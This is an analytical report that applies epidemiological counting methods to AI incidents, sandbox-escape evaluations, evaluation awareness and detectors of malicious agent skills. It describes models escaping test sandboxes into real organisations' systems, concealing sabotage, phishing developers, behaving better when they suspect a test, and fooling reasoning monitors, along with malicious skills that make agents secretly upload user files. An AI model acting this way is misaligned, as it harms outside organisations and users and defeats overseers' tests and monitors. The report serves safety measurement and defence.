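The share of tempting tasks can also change from one model to the next. O'Rahilly and Kaviani note that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox. A newer model may be tempted every day by a weakness that an older model would never have noticed. A developer could therefore halve the rate under temptation and still see more incidents. The share is certainly not zero, since Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes models that got from a test into the systems of real organisations.

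However, the models in Siren ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products, so the same model would probably misbehave less often in a product, even in a tempting situation.

Fixed scenarios are much better suited to comparing models or remedies, because the unknown share of tempting tasks then matters less. When Anthropic adds six rules to the instructions and changes nothing else, the fall in the rate is an effect of the rules on those scenarios. Comparisons between models work the same way unless one model is more likely to notice that the scenario is a test.

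### When a model recognises the test

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines evaluation awareness as a situation in which an AI system detects that it is in an evaluation. If this changes what the model does, the test measures a mixture of two rates. Let w be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test:

measured rate = w × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − w) × rate when it doesn't

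If a model suspects a test in a fraction w of decoys, and never misbehaves when it does, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting is the measured rate divided by (1 − w). A measured rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 2% if the model was suspicious half the time, and 10% if it was suspicious 90% of the time. If the model is always suspicious, the measured rate is zero regardless of how it would behave in real use.

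This could explain some of the improvement in Siren. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) reports Anthropic's caution that its newer models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. If the newest models, when unsuspecting, are as prone to misaligned use as Mythos 5.1, which did it in 12.7% of scenarios, they would have to suspect a test in at least 87% of scenarios, and behave perfectly in all of those, to reach the 1.6% rate of the worst of them. But then they could have reached outside in no more than 13% of scenarios, and they did so in 21% to 32%.

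So if suspicion makes a model stay inside the sandbox, it can't explain the whole improvement. It could still do so if a suspicious model looks around outside but avoids using what it finds, which would not be unreasonable in a test. 杨 reports that Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models do better, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It concealed its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to mean anything, but there is no sign in these runs that suspicion restrained the model. A model that thinks the situation is fictional may see no harm in behaving badly, in which case the test would overstate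 the danger.

A model may also not write down everything it suspects, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can look for suspicion in the model's internal activations instead. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, by savvyoverthinking, summarises one such experiment from the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic found patterns in the activations that represented knowledge of being tested. When its researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more, especially by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. This is the best evidence here that a model can look safer than it is because it recognises a test, although suppressing the patterns may also have affected the model in other ways. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from the same model, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but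 not negligible, and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

A model may also recognize a test because the test was described in its training data. Anthropic avoided this in a study of training methods by using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training came before the company published the test scenarios. This rules out memory of the scenarios, but a model could still recognize an implausibly convenient opportunity as a likely trap.

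AISI tried to find out how models recognise a test. It built its simulated workplace on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic for testing how models behave, and changed it to look more like real use of a coding agent. Models then raised the possibility of a test much less often. AISI also took summaries of real tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them in the simulated workplace. When asked, models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the real ones. But they could still tell AISI's sabotage tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves were not convincing.

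That problem is hard to remove, because a tempting opportunity is unusual by design. A subtler one would be harder to recognise as a test, but the model might also miss it, and a run in which the model misses the bait is no evidence of restraint. The models' success at spotting tests also doesn't prove that they behave differently in them. AISI had asked them directly whether they were looking at a test, and a model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it while working.

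Decoys can also be placed in real work. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) proposes this as a defence, using decoys to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes. Placing a fake credential in a real company's files doesn't require inventing colleagues or deadlines, because the surrounding tasks are genuine. The operator could also count the tasks an agent completed with the credential within reach, and use that as the denominator when calculating how often agents misuse it. An agent might still recognise the credential as fake, and the decoy would miss any misbehaviour that didn't involve it.

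## Active case-finding and estimates of the cases missed

A decoy records only the attackers or models that take the bait. Clinics likewise see only the patients who come in, and epidemiologists have developed several ways to find the cases that clinics miss.

### Four ways to collect cases

In passive reporting, officials wait for other people to send them cases. Doctors in many countries have to notify the authorities when they diagnose measles, but a child who never sees a doctor doesn't appear in the figures. Public AI incident databases are similarly passive, but rely mostly on journalists. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a September 1 entry in a public incident monitor, describes events between April and July. The monitor depends on news, so it had nothing to record until Anthropic announced the events on July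 30.

Active case-finding means searching a population for cases. Health workers do this when they X-ray everyone in a prison for tuberculosis. The searches of skill registries are an AI example, because the researchers collected every skill they could instead of waiting for users to complain.

Sentinel surveillance relies on a few sites that report thoroughly. For example, a fixed group of family doctors may count their patients with flu-like symptoms each week and record how many people they serve, so that officials can follow the rate without hearing from every doctor in the country. California plays a similar role for self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that every company testing such cars on the state's public roads has to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year.

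A look-back is a search of old records or samples prompted by a first case. When a blood donor tests positive for HIV, the blood service traces the people who received that donor's earlier donations. In the summer of 2026, several AI organisations searched their own records in a similar way.

### The look-backs of summer 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI projects. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. It searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations in which its models might have had internet access. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The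 State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. If so, a register that relied on victims' reports would have contained at most one of these incidents.

This first search, which Anthropic ran with an AI agent, missed a set of records in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million records of tests and training. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the software flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

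The wider search found all four incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, finding four out of four is compatible with missing up to 53% of incidents. The search's designers also knew what the four incidents looked like, and nobody rechecked the other 472 million records.

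Anthropic separately tested monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the most serious of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. The Claude review found that incident, but a reviewer that reads the same reasoning could make the same mistake in other cases.

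The UK's AI Security Institute discovered its case when its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system on July 28. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models. It then reviewed all of these runs, which contained over 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

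The alarm revealed a problem, but the count came from the complete review. An alarm can save a lot of time, since Anthropic's oldest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. But it responds only to unusual-looking network activity, so it can't replace the review. AISI has also begun reviewing about 40,000 earlier test runs.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it searched. These rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, but they aren't directly comparable as measures of how dangerous the models were. AISI used a single challenge and deliberately gave the agents internet access, while Anthropic's 141,000 runs came from many tests in which a model might not have had access. A fair comparison would divide the number of affected runs by the number in which the model actually had access.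 Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because both organisations had turned off safeguards that come with the public products.

### Tracing from a known case

Outbreak investigators ask each patient whom they have met. Someone who finds a malicious skill can similarly look for others by the same publisher or with the same text. Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 85 came from one publisher. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of text, so an investigator with one copy could have found the other 84 with a simple text search. Patterns for both collecting credentials and running outside code appeared in 83 of the 85, but in only 5 of the remaining 72 skills.

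The researchers also traced connections between accounts. They linked one family of skills to three publishers who all used the same software packages and infrastructure.

Much of the real-world part of *MalSkillBench* came from tracing. Registries often delete malicious skills soon after someone reports them, so the researchers started with public reports, then looked for other skills by the same accounts or with similar tags and topics. They recovered deleted skills from the version histories of code repositories and compared each one with the original report to avoid collecting a later, repaired version. They found 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts. Two accounts had published 569 of them, and the other 48 averaged fewer than three each. Only 193 skills remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates.

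Tracing is efficient, but it over-represents large campaigns. Suppose each malicious skill has a 1% chance of being publicly reported. A campaign with 300 skills then has a 95% chance of at least one report, after which an investigator can trace the other 299. An attacker who publishes a single skill has only a 1% chance of discovery, so even if there were thousands of such attackers, a traced collection would contain very few of their skills. The 703 skills are therefore much better evidence of what the large campaigns did than of how many small ones there were.

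### Counting campaigns or items

The right unit for counting malicious skills depends on who will use the count. If 200 guests fall ill after a wedding, for example, the hospital has 200 patients to treat, while the food inspector has one kitchen to find.

A user who wants to know the chance of picking a malicious skill at random needs a count of skills, as does a registry that has to remove every malicious copy. Estimating the number of victims requires a count of installations, because one popular malicious skill does more damage than a hundred copies that nobody installs.

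Campaigns are the better unit for questions about attackers. Suppose a registry finds five malicious skills from five publishers in one week, and 100 from a single publisher the next. The number of skills has risen twentyfold, but the number of attackers has fallen from five to one. Counting attackers is the better way to tell whether skill attacks are spreading among criminals. Campaigns are also better for testing detectors, because catching 85 copies of one template is closer to one success than to 85.

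The choice makes a large difference in all the collections described so far:

| Collection | Count of items | Count of larger units |
|---|---|---|
| Skills confirmed by Liu, Chen and colleagues | 157 skills | 73, counting the 85 similar skills once |
| Real skills in MalSkillBench | 703 skills | 193 without duplicates, from 50 accounts |
| Anthropic's four incidents | 7 runs | 4 incidents, all in tests built by one partner |
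| AISI's incident | 19 actions | 10 runs of one challenge |

Counting campaigns takes more judgement than counting accounts, because one person can open several accounts and two attackers can copy the same template. Publishing both counts, with the rule used to group accounts into campaigns, is safest because readers can then choose between them.

### Estimating how many cases two searches missed

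Neither tracing nor screening shows how many cases remain undiscovered. If two searches cover the same population, however, the overlap between their results gives some indication. Suppose the first search finds n1 cases, the second finds n2, and m cases appear in both. If the second search is equally likely to find a case whether or not the first one did, it should find the same share of the first search's cases as of all N cases:

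m / n1 = n2 / N

Rearranging gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They caught some, tagged and released them, and then counted the tagged animals in a second catch. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists later uses for HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases, where the two "catches" are usually separate lists of patients.

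Suppose two searches of a registry find 120 and 90 malicious skills, with 60 in common. The estimated total is 120 × 90 / 60, or 180. The searches found 150 different skills between them, so both of them missed about 30:

| | Second search found | Second search missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search found | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| First search missed | 30 | 30 (estimated) | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 180 |

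Allowing for chance, the usual 95% interval for the total is about 161 to 198.

Suppose the registry also contains 120 malicious skills that neither search can detect, perhaps because they wait a day before acting and both searches run each skill for only one minute. The true total is now 300, but the two searches still find 120 and 90, with 60 in common, so the estimate of 180 and its interval don't change. The searches have actually missed 150 cases instead of 30. The first search's sensitivity appears to be 67% but is actually 40%. Repeating both searches would not reveal the mistake.

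The estimate can be too low even when both searches have some chance of finding every case. Suppose each search has a 90% chance of finding each of 100 obvious cases and a 10% chance of finding each of 200 subtle ones. On average, each search finds 110 cases, 83 of which the other also finds. The estimate is then 146, less than half of the true 300, because both searches mostly find the same obvious cases.

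Other problems push the estimate up. If each search in the original example also included 30 harmless skills by mistake, with no overlap between the two sets of mistakes, the searches would report 150 and 120 skills with the same 60 in common, and the estimate would rise from 180 to 300.

Removals also inflate the result. If the registry deleted half of the first search's 120 finds before the second search began, the second search would find about 60 cases, 30 of them in common with the first, and the estimate would be 240. This makes it risky to apply the formula to the registry searches by Liu, Chen and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, even though both covered skills.rest and SkillsMP. Only 57 of the first team's 157 skills were still available when the second team tried to repeat the work, so removals alone could explain a small overlap. New uploads are also a problem, because the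 first search could not have found malicious skills added after it. Liu, Chen and colleagues mention a later count with 12.6 times as many skills as their January collection.

### Whether ClawHub's scanners are independent enough

Scanners that run on the same skills at about the same time avoid the problem of removals. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three scanners that ClawHub uses: VirusTotal, a set of static rules, and skillspector. The data cover 67,453 skills as of May 31, 2026.

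The scanners agreed little. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at most 0.08 for any pair of scanners.

The scanners probably agree so little because most of their flags fell on harmless skills, not because they detect malicious skills independently, as capture-recapture requires. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and the static rules flagged 4,434, with 586 in common. Treating those flags as cases gives an estimate of about 39,500 malicious skills, or 59% of the registry. The other two pairs of scanners give 41,500 and 52,200. These estimates are meaningless, because two scanners that flagged skills at random would, on average, produce an estimate close to the size of the whole registry.

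The estimate depends on whether the scanners are independent among skills that really are malicious. ClawHub's automated review judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and the static rules 26. Since 154 had a flag from at least one of the two, 22 must have had both. The formula gives 150 × 26 / 22, or about 177 malicious skills in total. This implies that the two scanners missed about 23, but the review's list contains 52 that neither flagged.

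VirusTotal flagged 85% of the skills that the static rules had caught and 71% of the others. With only 26 skills in the first group, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. But both scanners examine files for suspicious code and patterns, so they probably share some blind spots, especially for attacks in plain English.

The list of 206 is also a poor standard for judging the scanners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced nearly all the verdicts and was given the scanners' results first, so a skill that no scanner flagged was less likely to be listed. Fifty such skills were still listed because of other evidence, such as their origin or moderation history. Some of the 206 may not attack their users. One is a browser tool that openly advertises ways around websites' bot checks, so whether it counts depends on the case definition.

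Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners specialise in different dangers, and point out that skillspector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills. They also report that the other 192 had no skillspector result, so skillspector flagged every malicious skill for which it has a recorded result. But these 14 results don't show how well it detects malicious skills in general, and it can't serve as a second search for the 192 skills it never examined.

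The scanners are therefore not independent enough to estimate how many malicious skills remain on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues don't attempt such an estimate. They plan to have people label a sample of skills, with extra weight on those where the scanners disagree. That would help explain the disagreements, but it would help little in estimating the number of missed cases unless the sample also included enough skills that no scanner had flagged.

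### Using a random sample as the second search

Ge and colleagues made the second search independent of the first by using a random sample. They wanted to count recurrences of breast cancer among patients in a Georgia cancer registry. An existing system flagged possible recurrences, but it missed some and included false alarms. So they drew 200 patients at random, regardless of whether the system had flagged them, and trained staff read each patient's medical records.

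The sample supplies two missing numbers, namely the precision of the existing flags and the rate of cases among people without flags. In its simplest form, the estimate is

N = precision × number flagged + (unflagged cases in the sample / share of the population sampled)

For example, suppose a scanner flags 500 of a registry's 10,000 skills, and reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 10,000. The sample includes 50 flagged skills, of which 30 are malicious, and 950 unflagged skills, of which 5 are malicious. The scanner's estimated precision is 60%, so about 300 of the 500 flagged skills are malicious. The sample covers a tenth of the registry, so the 5 malicious skills that the scanner missed in it imply about 50 missed overall, for a total of about 350 malicious skills.

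Random sampling can estimate how many delayed attacks both searches missed in the earlier example, but only if careful reviewers can recognise those attacks.

The method also takes a lot of reviewing time when harms are very rare. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than two malicious skills on average, and one reviewer would need 250 to 500 hours to read the sample at 15 to 30 minutes a skill. Reviewers could save time by sampling more heavily from suspicious groups, as long as they also read some skills from every group and correct for the different sampling rates.

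### Incident databases as disease surveillance

For most AI harms, the only record available is a database of news stories, because there is no registry to sample. In 2026, two groups tried to estimate trends from such databases by correcting for growth in AI use, late reporting and media attention.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether news-based records of self-driving car incidents track California's mandatory collision reports. They took 75 incidents from the public AI Incident Database. In the period both sources cover, the database recorded up to four incidents a month and California up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were barely related, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delays raised the correlation only to 0.20.

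They also used each source to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two sources agreed on 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Part of this disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that never applied to California's data. In the remaining months the sources agreed about a third of the time, which is still poor. The sources also count different things, since a minor bump has to go into a collision report but rarely makes the news.

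Late reports make the counts for the most recent months too low. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database. Statisticians can correct for this by "nowcasting", which uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If 40% of incidents are usually reported within a month, and last month has six reports so far, the corrected count is 15. The correction fails if the delays change, for example because journalists have become more interested in the subject.

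Adjusting for exposure can change the direction of a trend. The number of self-driving incidents was roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues therefore attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. The data are too sparse to confirm the decline, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

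They conclude that statistical models alone can't determine the phase of a harm from news reports, but that experts can use the reports to judge it soundly. As an example, they read the database entries themselves and identified three turning points in California: the arrival of Waymo, the arrival of its competitor Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal. This is plausible but weak evidence, because they already knew the industry's history. In a better test, experts would classify a harm before they learned the outcome.

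Mengesha and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether harm grew faster or slower than exposure between two periods. Their main example is Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, harm grew more slowly than exposure, and the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%.

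Counting news stories would have given a very different impression. Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimated fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's data. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of unsatisfactory answers. They derived that share from OpenAI's published tests and applied it to every chatbot. If other companies' chatbots improved more slowly, the true rate fell by less. Mengesha and colleagues allow for some of this uncertainty. They give a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while exposure rose, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 31% probability that there was no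 clear trend.

Deliberate attacks were harder to classify because the method requires a measure of exposure. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify it for voice-cloning fraud only by using the general population as the denominator, instead of the people criminals had targeted.

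Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents and measured exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also removed the part of the trend that followed Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump still appeared after reasonable changes to the model's settings.

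But popularity among developers doesn't measure how often criminals use a program. The correction for media attention may also remove some of the real harm, because a wave of deepfakes makes people search for the word. The researchers also used their own judgement to label the current phase. Their full set of rules labelled it "endemic and mitigated", but they changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the underlying risk. Mengesha and colleagues' refusal to classify deepfake scams is better supported, although it concerns a narrower group of incidents. The available data show that reports of deepfakes increased, but not whether attempted scams became more likely to succeed or criminals made more attempts.

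## What detectors built on known patterns leave out

Searching a whole registry avoids the gaps in news reports, but most searches closely examine only the skills that match a known pattern, so they miss any malicious skill that doesn't. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. When researchers check only the items a detector flagged, they don't record the harmful items it missed, which makes the detector look more sensitive than it is.

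### The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern

Liu, Chen and colleagues searched 98,380 skills for 14 patterns. They classed the 94,093 skills (95.6%) that matched none as likely benign. Their audit for missed attacks covered only skills that had matched a pattern.

The closest they came to auditing the others was a random sample of 150, which served as the harmless half of their precision test after two researchers had read each skill's code and run it. They replaced 12 skills that the researchers disagreed about and don't report what those 12 turned out to be.

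The 12 skills the researchers replaced matter more here than the 150 they kept. If one of the 162 was malicious, the same rate across all the unmatched skills would mean about 580 malicious ones, nearly four times the 157 they confirmed. Even if none was, up to about 1,700 of the unmatched skills could still be malicious by the rule of three.

A search built on patterns can also be criticised as circular, since researchers could define malicious behaviour with a list of patterns and then report that the malicious skills they found match the list. Liu, Chen and colleagues answer that they used their patterns only to select candidates. They counted a skill that matched the pattern for harvesting credentials as malicious only if they saw it send credentials to an outside address.

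This gives good reason to think that each of the 157 skills on the list belongs there, which supports the list's precision. It doesn't measure sensitivity, because skills that matched no pattern were never run in a test where they could misbehave.

Some of the study's conclusions about attackers have the same limit. The researchers report 13 attack techniques, but they had defined only 14 patterns and could not have found any others. Every pattern came from a documented attack or risk, so an undocumented kind of attack could appear in the results only if the same skill also used a documented one.

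Gaps like these accounted for 83% of the misses that Yang and colleagues examined in detectors that use only rules. One weather skill, for example, added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the user's computer. NVIDIA's skillspector had a rule for this, but Cisco's skill-scanner didn't.

The pipeline of Liu, Chen and colleagues found 157 malicious skills in its original search. In a later test by the *MalSkills* team, it caught 9 of 100 malicious skills. If its detection rate had been the same in the original search, there would have been about 1,700 malicious skills in total, which is probably too high. The pipeline also failed to detect most of its own earlier finds when the *MalSkills* team reran it, so its patterns can't explain every miss.

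### Checking a sample of the rest

Reviewers can estimate how many malicious skills the patterns miss by checking some of the unmatched skills as thoroughly as the matched ones. Suppose they read and ran 3,000 of the 94,093 unmatched skills, chosen at random, and found them all clean. The upper bound on the malicious share would be 0.1%, or about 94 skills. Since reviewers found 157 malicious skills among the matched ones, the patterns would have caught at least 63% of the malicious skills that reviewers can recognise.

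At 15 to 30 minutes a skill, this would take each reviewer 750 to 1,500 hours. Lowering the bound on missed skills from 94 to 16, a tenth of the number found, would require reviewing more than 16,000 clean skills, which would take at least 4,000 hours.

Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. Every item gets a cheap test, and then a random sample from each result group gets an expensive one. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for medical tests in 1983. It calculates the share of cases in each group's sample, then applies that share to the whole group.

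Suppose that the reviewers found two malicious skills among the 3,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, this table counts every unconfirmed candidate as harmless:

| | All skills | Checked | Malicious among those checked | Estimated malicious in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a pattern | 4,287 | 4,287 | 157 | 157 |
| Matched none | 94,093 | 3,000 | 2 | 63 |
| Total | 98,380 | 7,287 | 159 | 220 |

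Reviewers checked every skill that matched a pattern but only 3% of the others, so figures based only on the checked skills overstate both the share of malicious skills the patterns catch (sensitivity) and the share of harmless skills they flag (the false-positive rate). Correcting for this lowers sensitivity from 157/159, or 99%, to 157/220, or 71%, and the false-positive rate from 4,130/7,128, or 58%, to 4,130/98,160, or 4.2%.

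The corrected estimate is still imprecise because the sample contained only two malicious skills, each representing about 31 in the registry. Allowing for chance, the number missed could be anywhere from 8 to 227, and the sensitivity from 41% to 95%.

The correction also works only if a skill's chance of being checked depends only on the scan result and other features that the researchers recorded and can adjust for. Dropping skills that reviewers disagreed about breaks this rule, because disputed skills are more likely than others to be malicious.

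Testing an AI system before release raises the same problem if a language model judges which outputs contain failures. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, combine this kind of judge with random checks. They require every true failure to have some chance of being checked. Otherwise, the judge could keep missing one kind of failure, and no amount of testing would reveal it. On a collection of coding sessions, the combined method needed 896 checked labels on average to reach a target that took 3,045 without the judge. But it also had to process 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045, so it saves money only if checking a session costs more than processing one.

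Dataset makers repeat the error when they treat a clean scan as proof that a skill is harmless. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this. It found 48,217 supposedly harmless skills in public sources but accepted only 2,251 for its main test set. It set the rest aside because the evidence that they were harmless was weak, such as a clean scan or no marketplace warning.

### Obvious cases, repeated finds and removals

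Researchers can check every item in an evaluation and still overrate a detector if the cases are too obvious. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A diagnostic test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse on people with early symptoms. The evaluation that produced the 99.6% precision figure has this bias, and replacing the 12 disputed skills made the bias worse.

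A test made up of discovered attacks can't measure how well a detector finds undiscovered ones. MalSkills, for example, includes a component that uses a language model to find sensitive operations that an attacker has disguised or only implied. When the researchers removed it, the number of malicious skills caught fell only from 92 to 91 out of 100. They suggest that it made so little difference because all 100 came from attacks already discovered, which tend to be explicit. That is plausible, but the result would have been the same if the component were useless.

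Feedback bias arises when the attacks found now supply the patterns, training data and test sets used later. MalSkills automates part of this process. When its language model repeatedly identifies the same sensitive operation in different skills, the software turns it into a fixed rule, after checking the rule on separate data. A rule costs far less to run than a language model, but an attack that appears only once never becomes a rule.

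Suppose attackers publish 100 skills of type A and 100 of type B, and a scanner catches 90 of type A and 10 of type B. A collection built from the skills it caught is 90% type A. A new detector that catches every A and no B would score 90% on that collection but catch only half the attacks. The 66-point gap between VirusTotal's scores on real and mixed test sets probably has a similar cause.

Removal bias arises because caught items disappear before others can study them. The public dataset of Liu, Chen and colleagues contains labels for the 157 skills but not the skills themselves, so Wang, Liu and colleagues had to use copies the first team had saved. The MalSkills team recovered 597 deleted skills from ClawHub's version history, but only 100 were distinct. There are good reasons to remove and restrict these files. Liu, Chen and colleagues give full samples only to researchers who apply,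 so that the dataset doesn't become a way of distributing malware.

Removals also distort later counts. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 11.9%. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of the same registry, identified 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9%. The second audit covered 301 fewer skills, about the drop expected if the registry had already deleted most of the malicious skills Koi found. The two audits also used different criteria, so removals may not explain the whole difference in rates.

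A collection of what is still online therefore contains mainly what scanners and users failed to notice, which is the opposite bias from a collection of reported attacks. It is a hard test for existing scanners, but it does not reliably show what attackers usually do.

### Whether unusual means malicious

Anomaly detection learns what normal items look like and flags whatever differs from them. For example, it might flag a skill that contacts an address no other skill uses. Because it doesn't start from known attacks, it can in principle detect a kind of attack that nobody has described.

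In 2010 Sommer and Paxson explained why this approach had struggled to detect break-ins on computer networks. *Mind the Gap* (2020) summarises their six reasons. Machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences, errors have serious consequences, normal activity varies enormously, sound evaluation is difficult, and attackers adapt. The sixth is a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what it means in practice. For example, a reviewer who learns that a skill is unlike any other still doesn't know whether it is an attack or a new idea.

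Attacks can also look normal. One of the 157 skills was a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script, which secretly uploaded the user's file. The text was 98.3% identical to the original, so a detector that measured how unusual it was would have found almost nothing. A detector that learned from ClawHub during the large campaign there could have treated the attackers' template as normal.

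Defenders of anomaly detection can reply that each skill should be compared with its own description rather than with other skills, since reading passwords is unusual for a calculator but ordinary for a password manager. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend this comparison. They found that 73.2% of the 157 malicious skills did something readers could not have inferred from the public documentation, and they argue that honest developers have no reason to hide what a skill does.

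However, 73.2% is a sensitivity, and they don't report how many harmless skills also do something undocumented. Honest developers may write poor documentation. Yang and colleagues traced 345 of the findings behind false alarms to a supposed mismatch between what a skill declared and what it did. In 43% of these, the mismatch was real, such as an exaggerated description or unnecessarily broad permissions, but the skill was harmless. In another 18%, the developer had not declared any permissions. In the remaining 39%, the detectors were wrong about the mismatch or had too little evidence for it. Two thirds of the 345 findings came from skillspector when it used a language model, which is specifically prompted to compare what a skill declares with what it does.

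Anomaly detection may be more useful for choosing what people check. In a two-phase sample, reviewers could read one in five of the most unusual unmatched skills and one in 50 of the others, then correct their estimate for the different rates. An unusual but harmless skill would take them half an hour at most, and its developer would face no accusation. If many attacks were unusual, the reviewers would find more of them in the same time. If not, the estimate would be less precise but still unbiased.

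### Families withheld from training

Researchers can simulate a new attack by withholding a known one from training. They divide malicious skills into families of related items, train a detector on some families, and test it on the rest. A random split doesn't simulate a new attack, because it can put copies of one template in both the training and test sets, which raises the detector's score for templates it was trained on.

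Wang, Liu and colleagues compared both kinds of split. They combined public datasets into a collection of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills, and grouped the malicious skills into families by the similarity of their text. They then trained simple classifiers based on the words in each skill.

Macro-F1 combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives malicious and harmless skills equal weight. The best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.932 on a random split and 0.916 when whole families were withheld, but 0.665 when three entire datasets were withheld.

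The small fall from 0.932 to 0.916 is weak evidence that the classifier recognises new kinds of attack. The families are groups of skills with similar text, so two families may use the same attack technique. Withholding every skill that steals credentials, for example, would be a harder test.

The large fall has a surprising cause. On the withheld datasets, the classifier still caught 95.6% of malicious skills, but it flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, compared with 9.4% on a random split. The same test skills gave very different results with three existing scanners:

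| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| skillspector, without a language model | 0% | 0.6% |

The classifier seems to have treated anything unfamiliar as malicious, the same confusion Sommer and Paxson described, although this classifier had trained on attacks. Its high sensitivity is therefore poor evidence that it recognised new attacks. In a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious, a flag from a detector with these error rates would raise the chance that a skill is malicious to only 0.24%.

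Part of the problem was that more than three quarters of the skills in the training data were malicious. Balancing the two classes reduced the share of harmless skills flagged to 43.3%. In the withheld datasets, most of the malicious skills came from a collection of constructed attacks that contributed no harmless ones, while 455 of the 545 harmless skills came from a different source. The classifier may therefore have been responding to differences between the sources as well as between malicious and harmless skills.

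SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so its warnings were misleading on this test. The other two scanners flagged almost nothing. But all the detectors received only the main instruction text, without any accompanying scripts, and the scanners might do better with complete skills.

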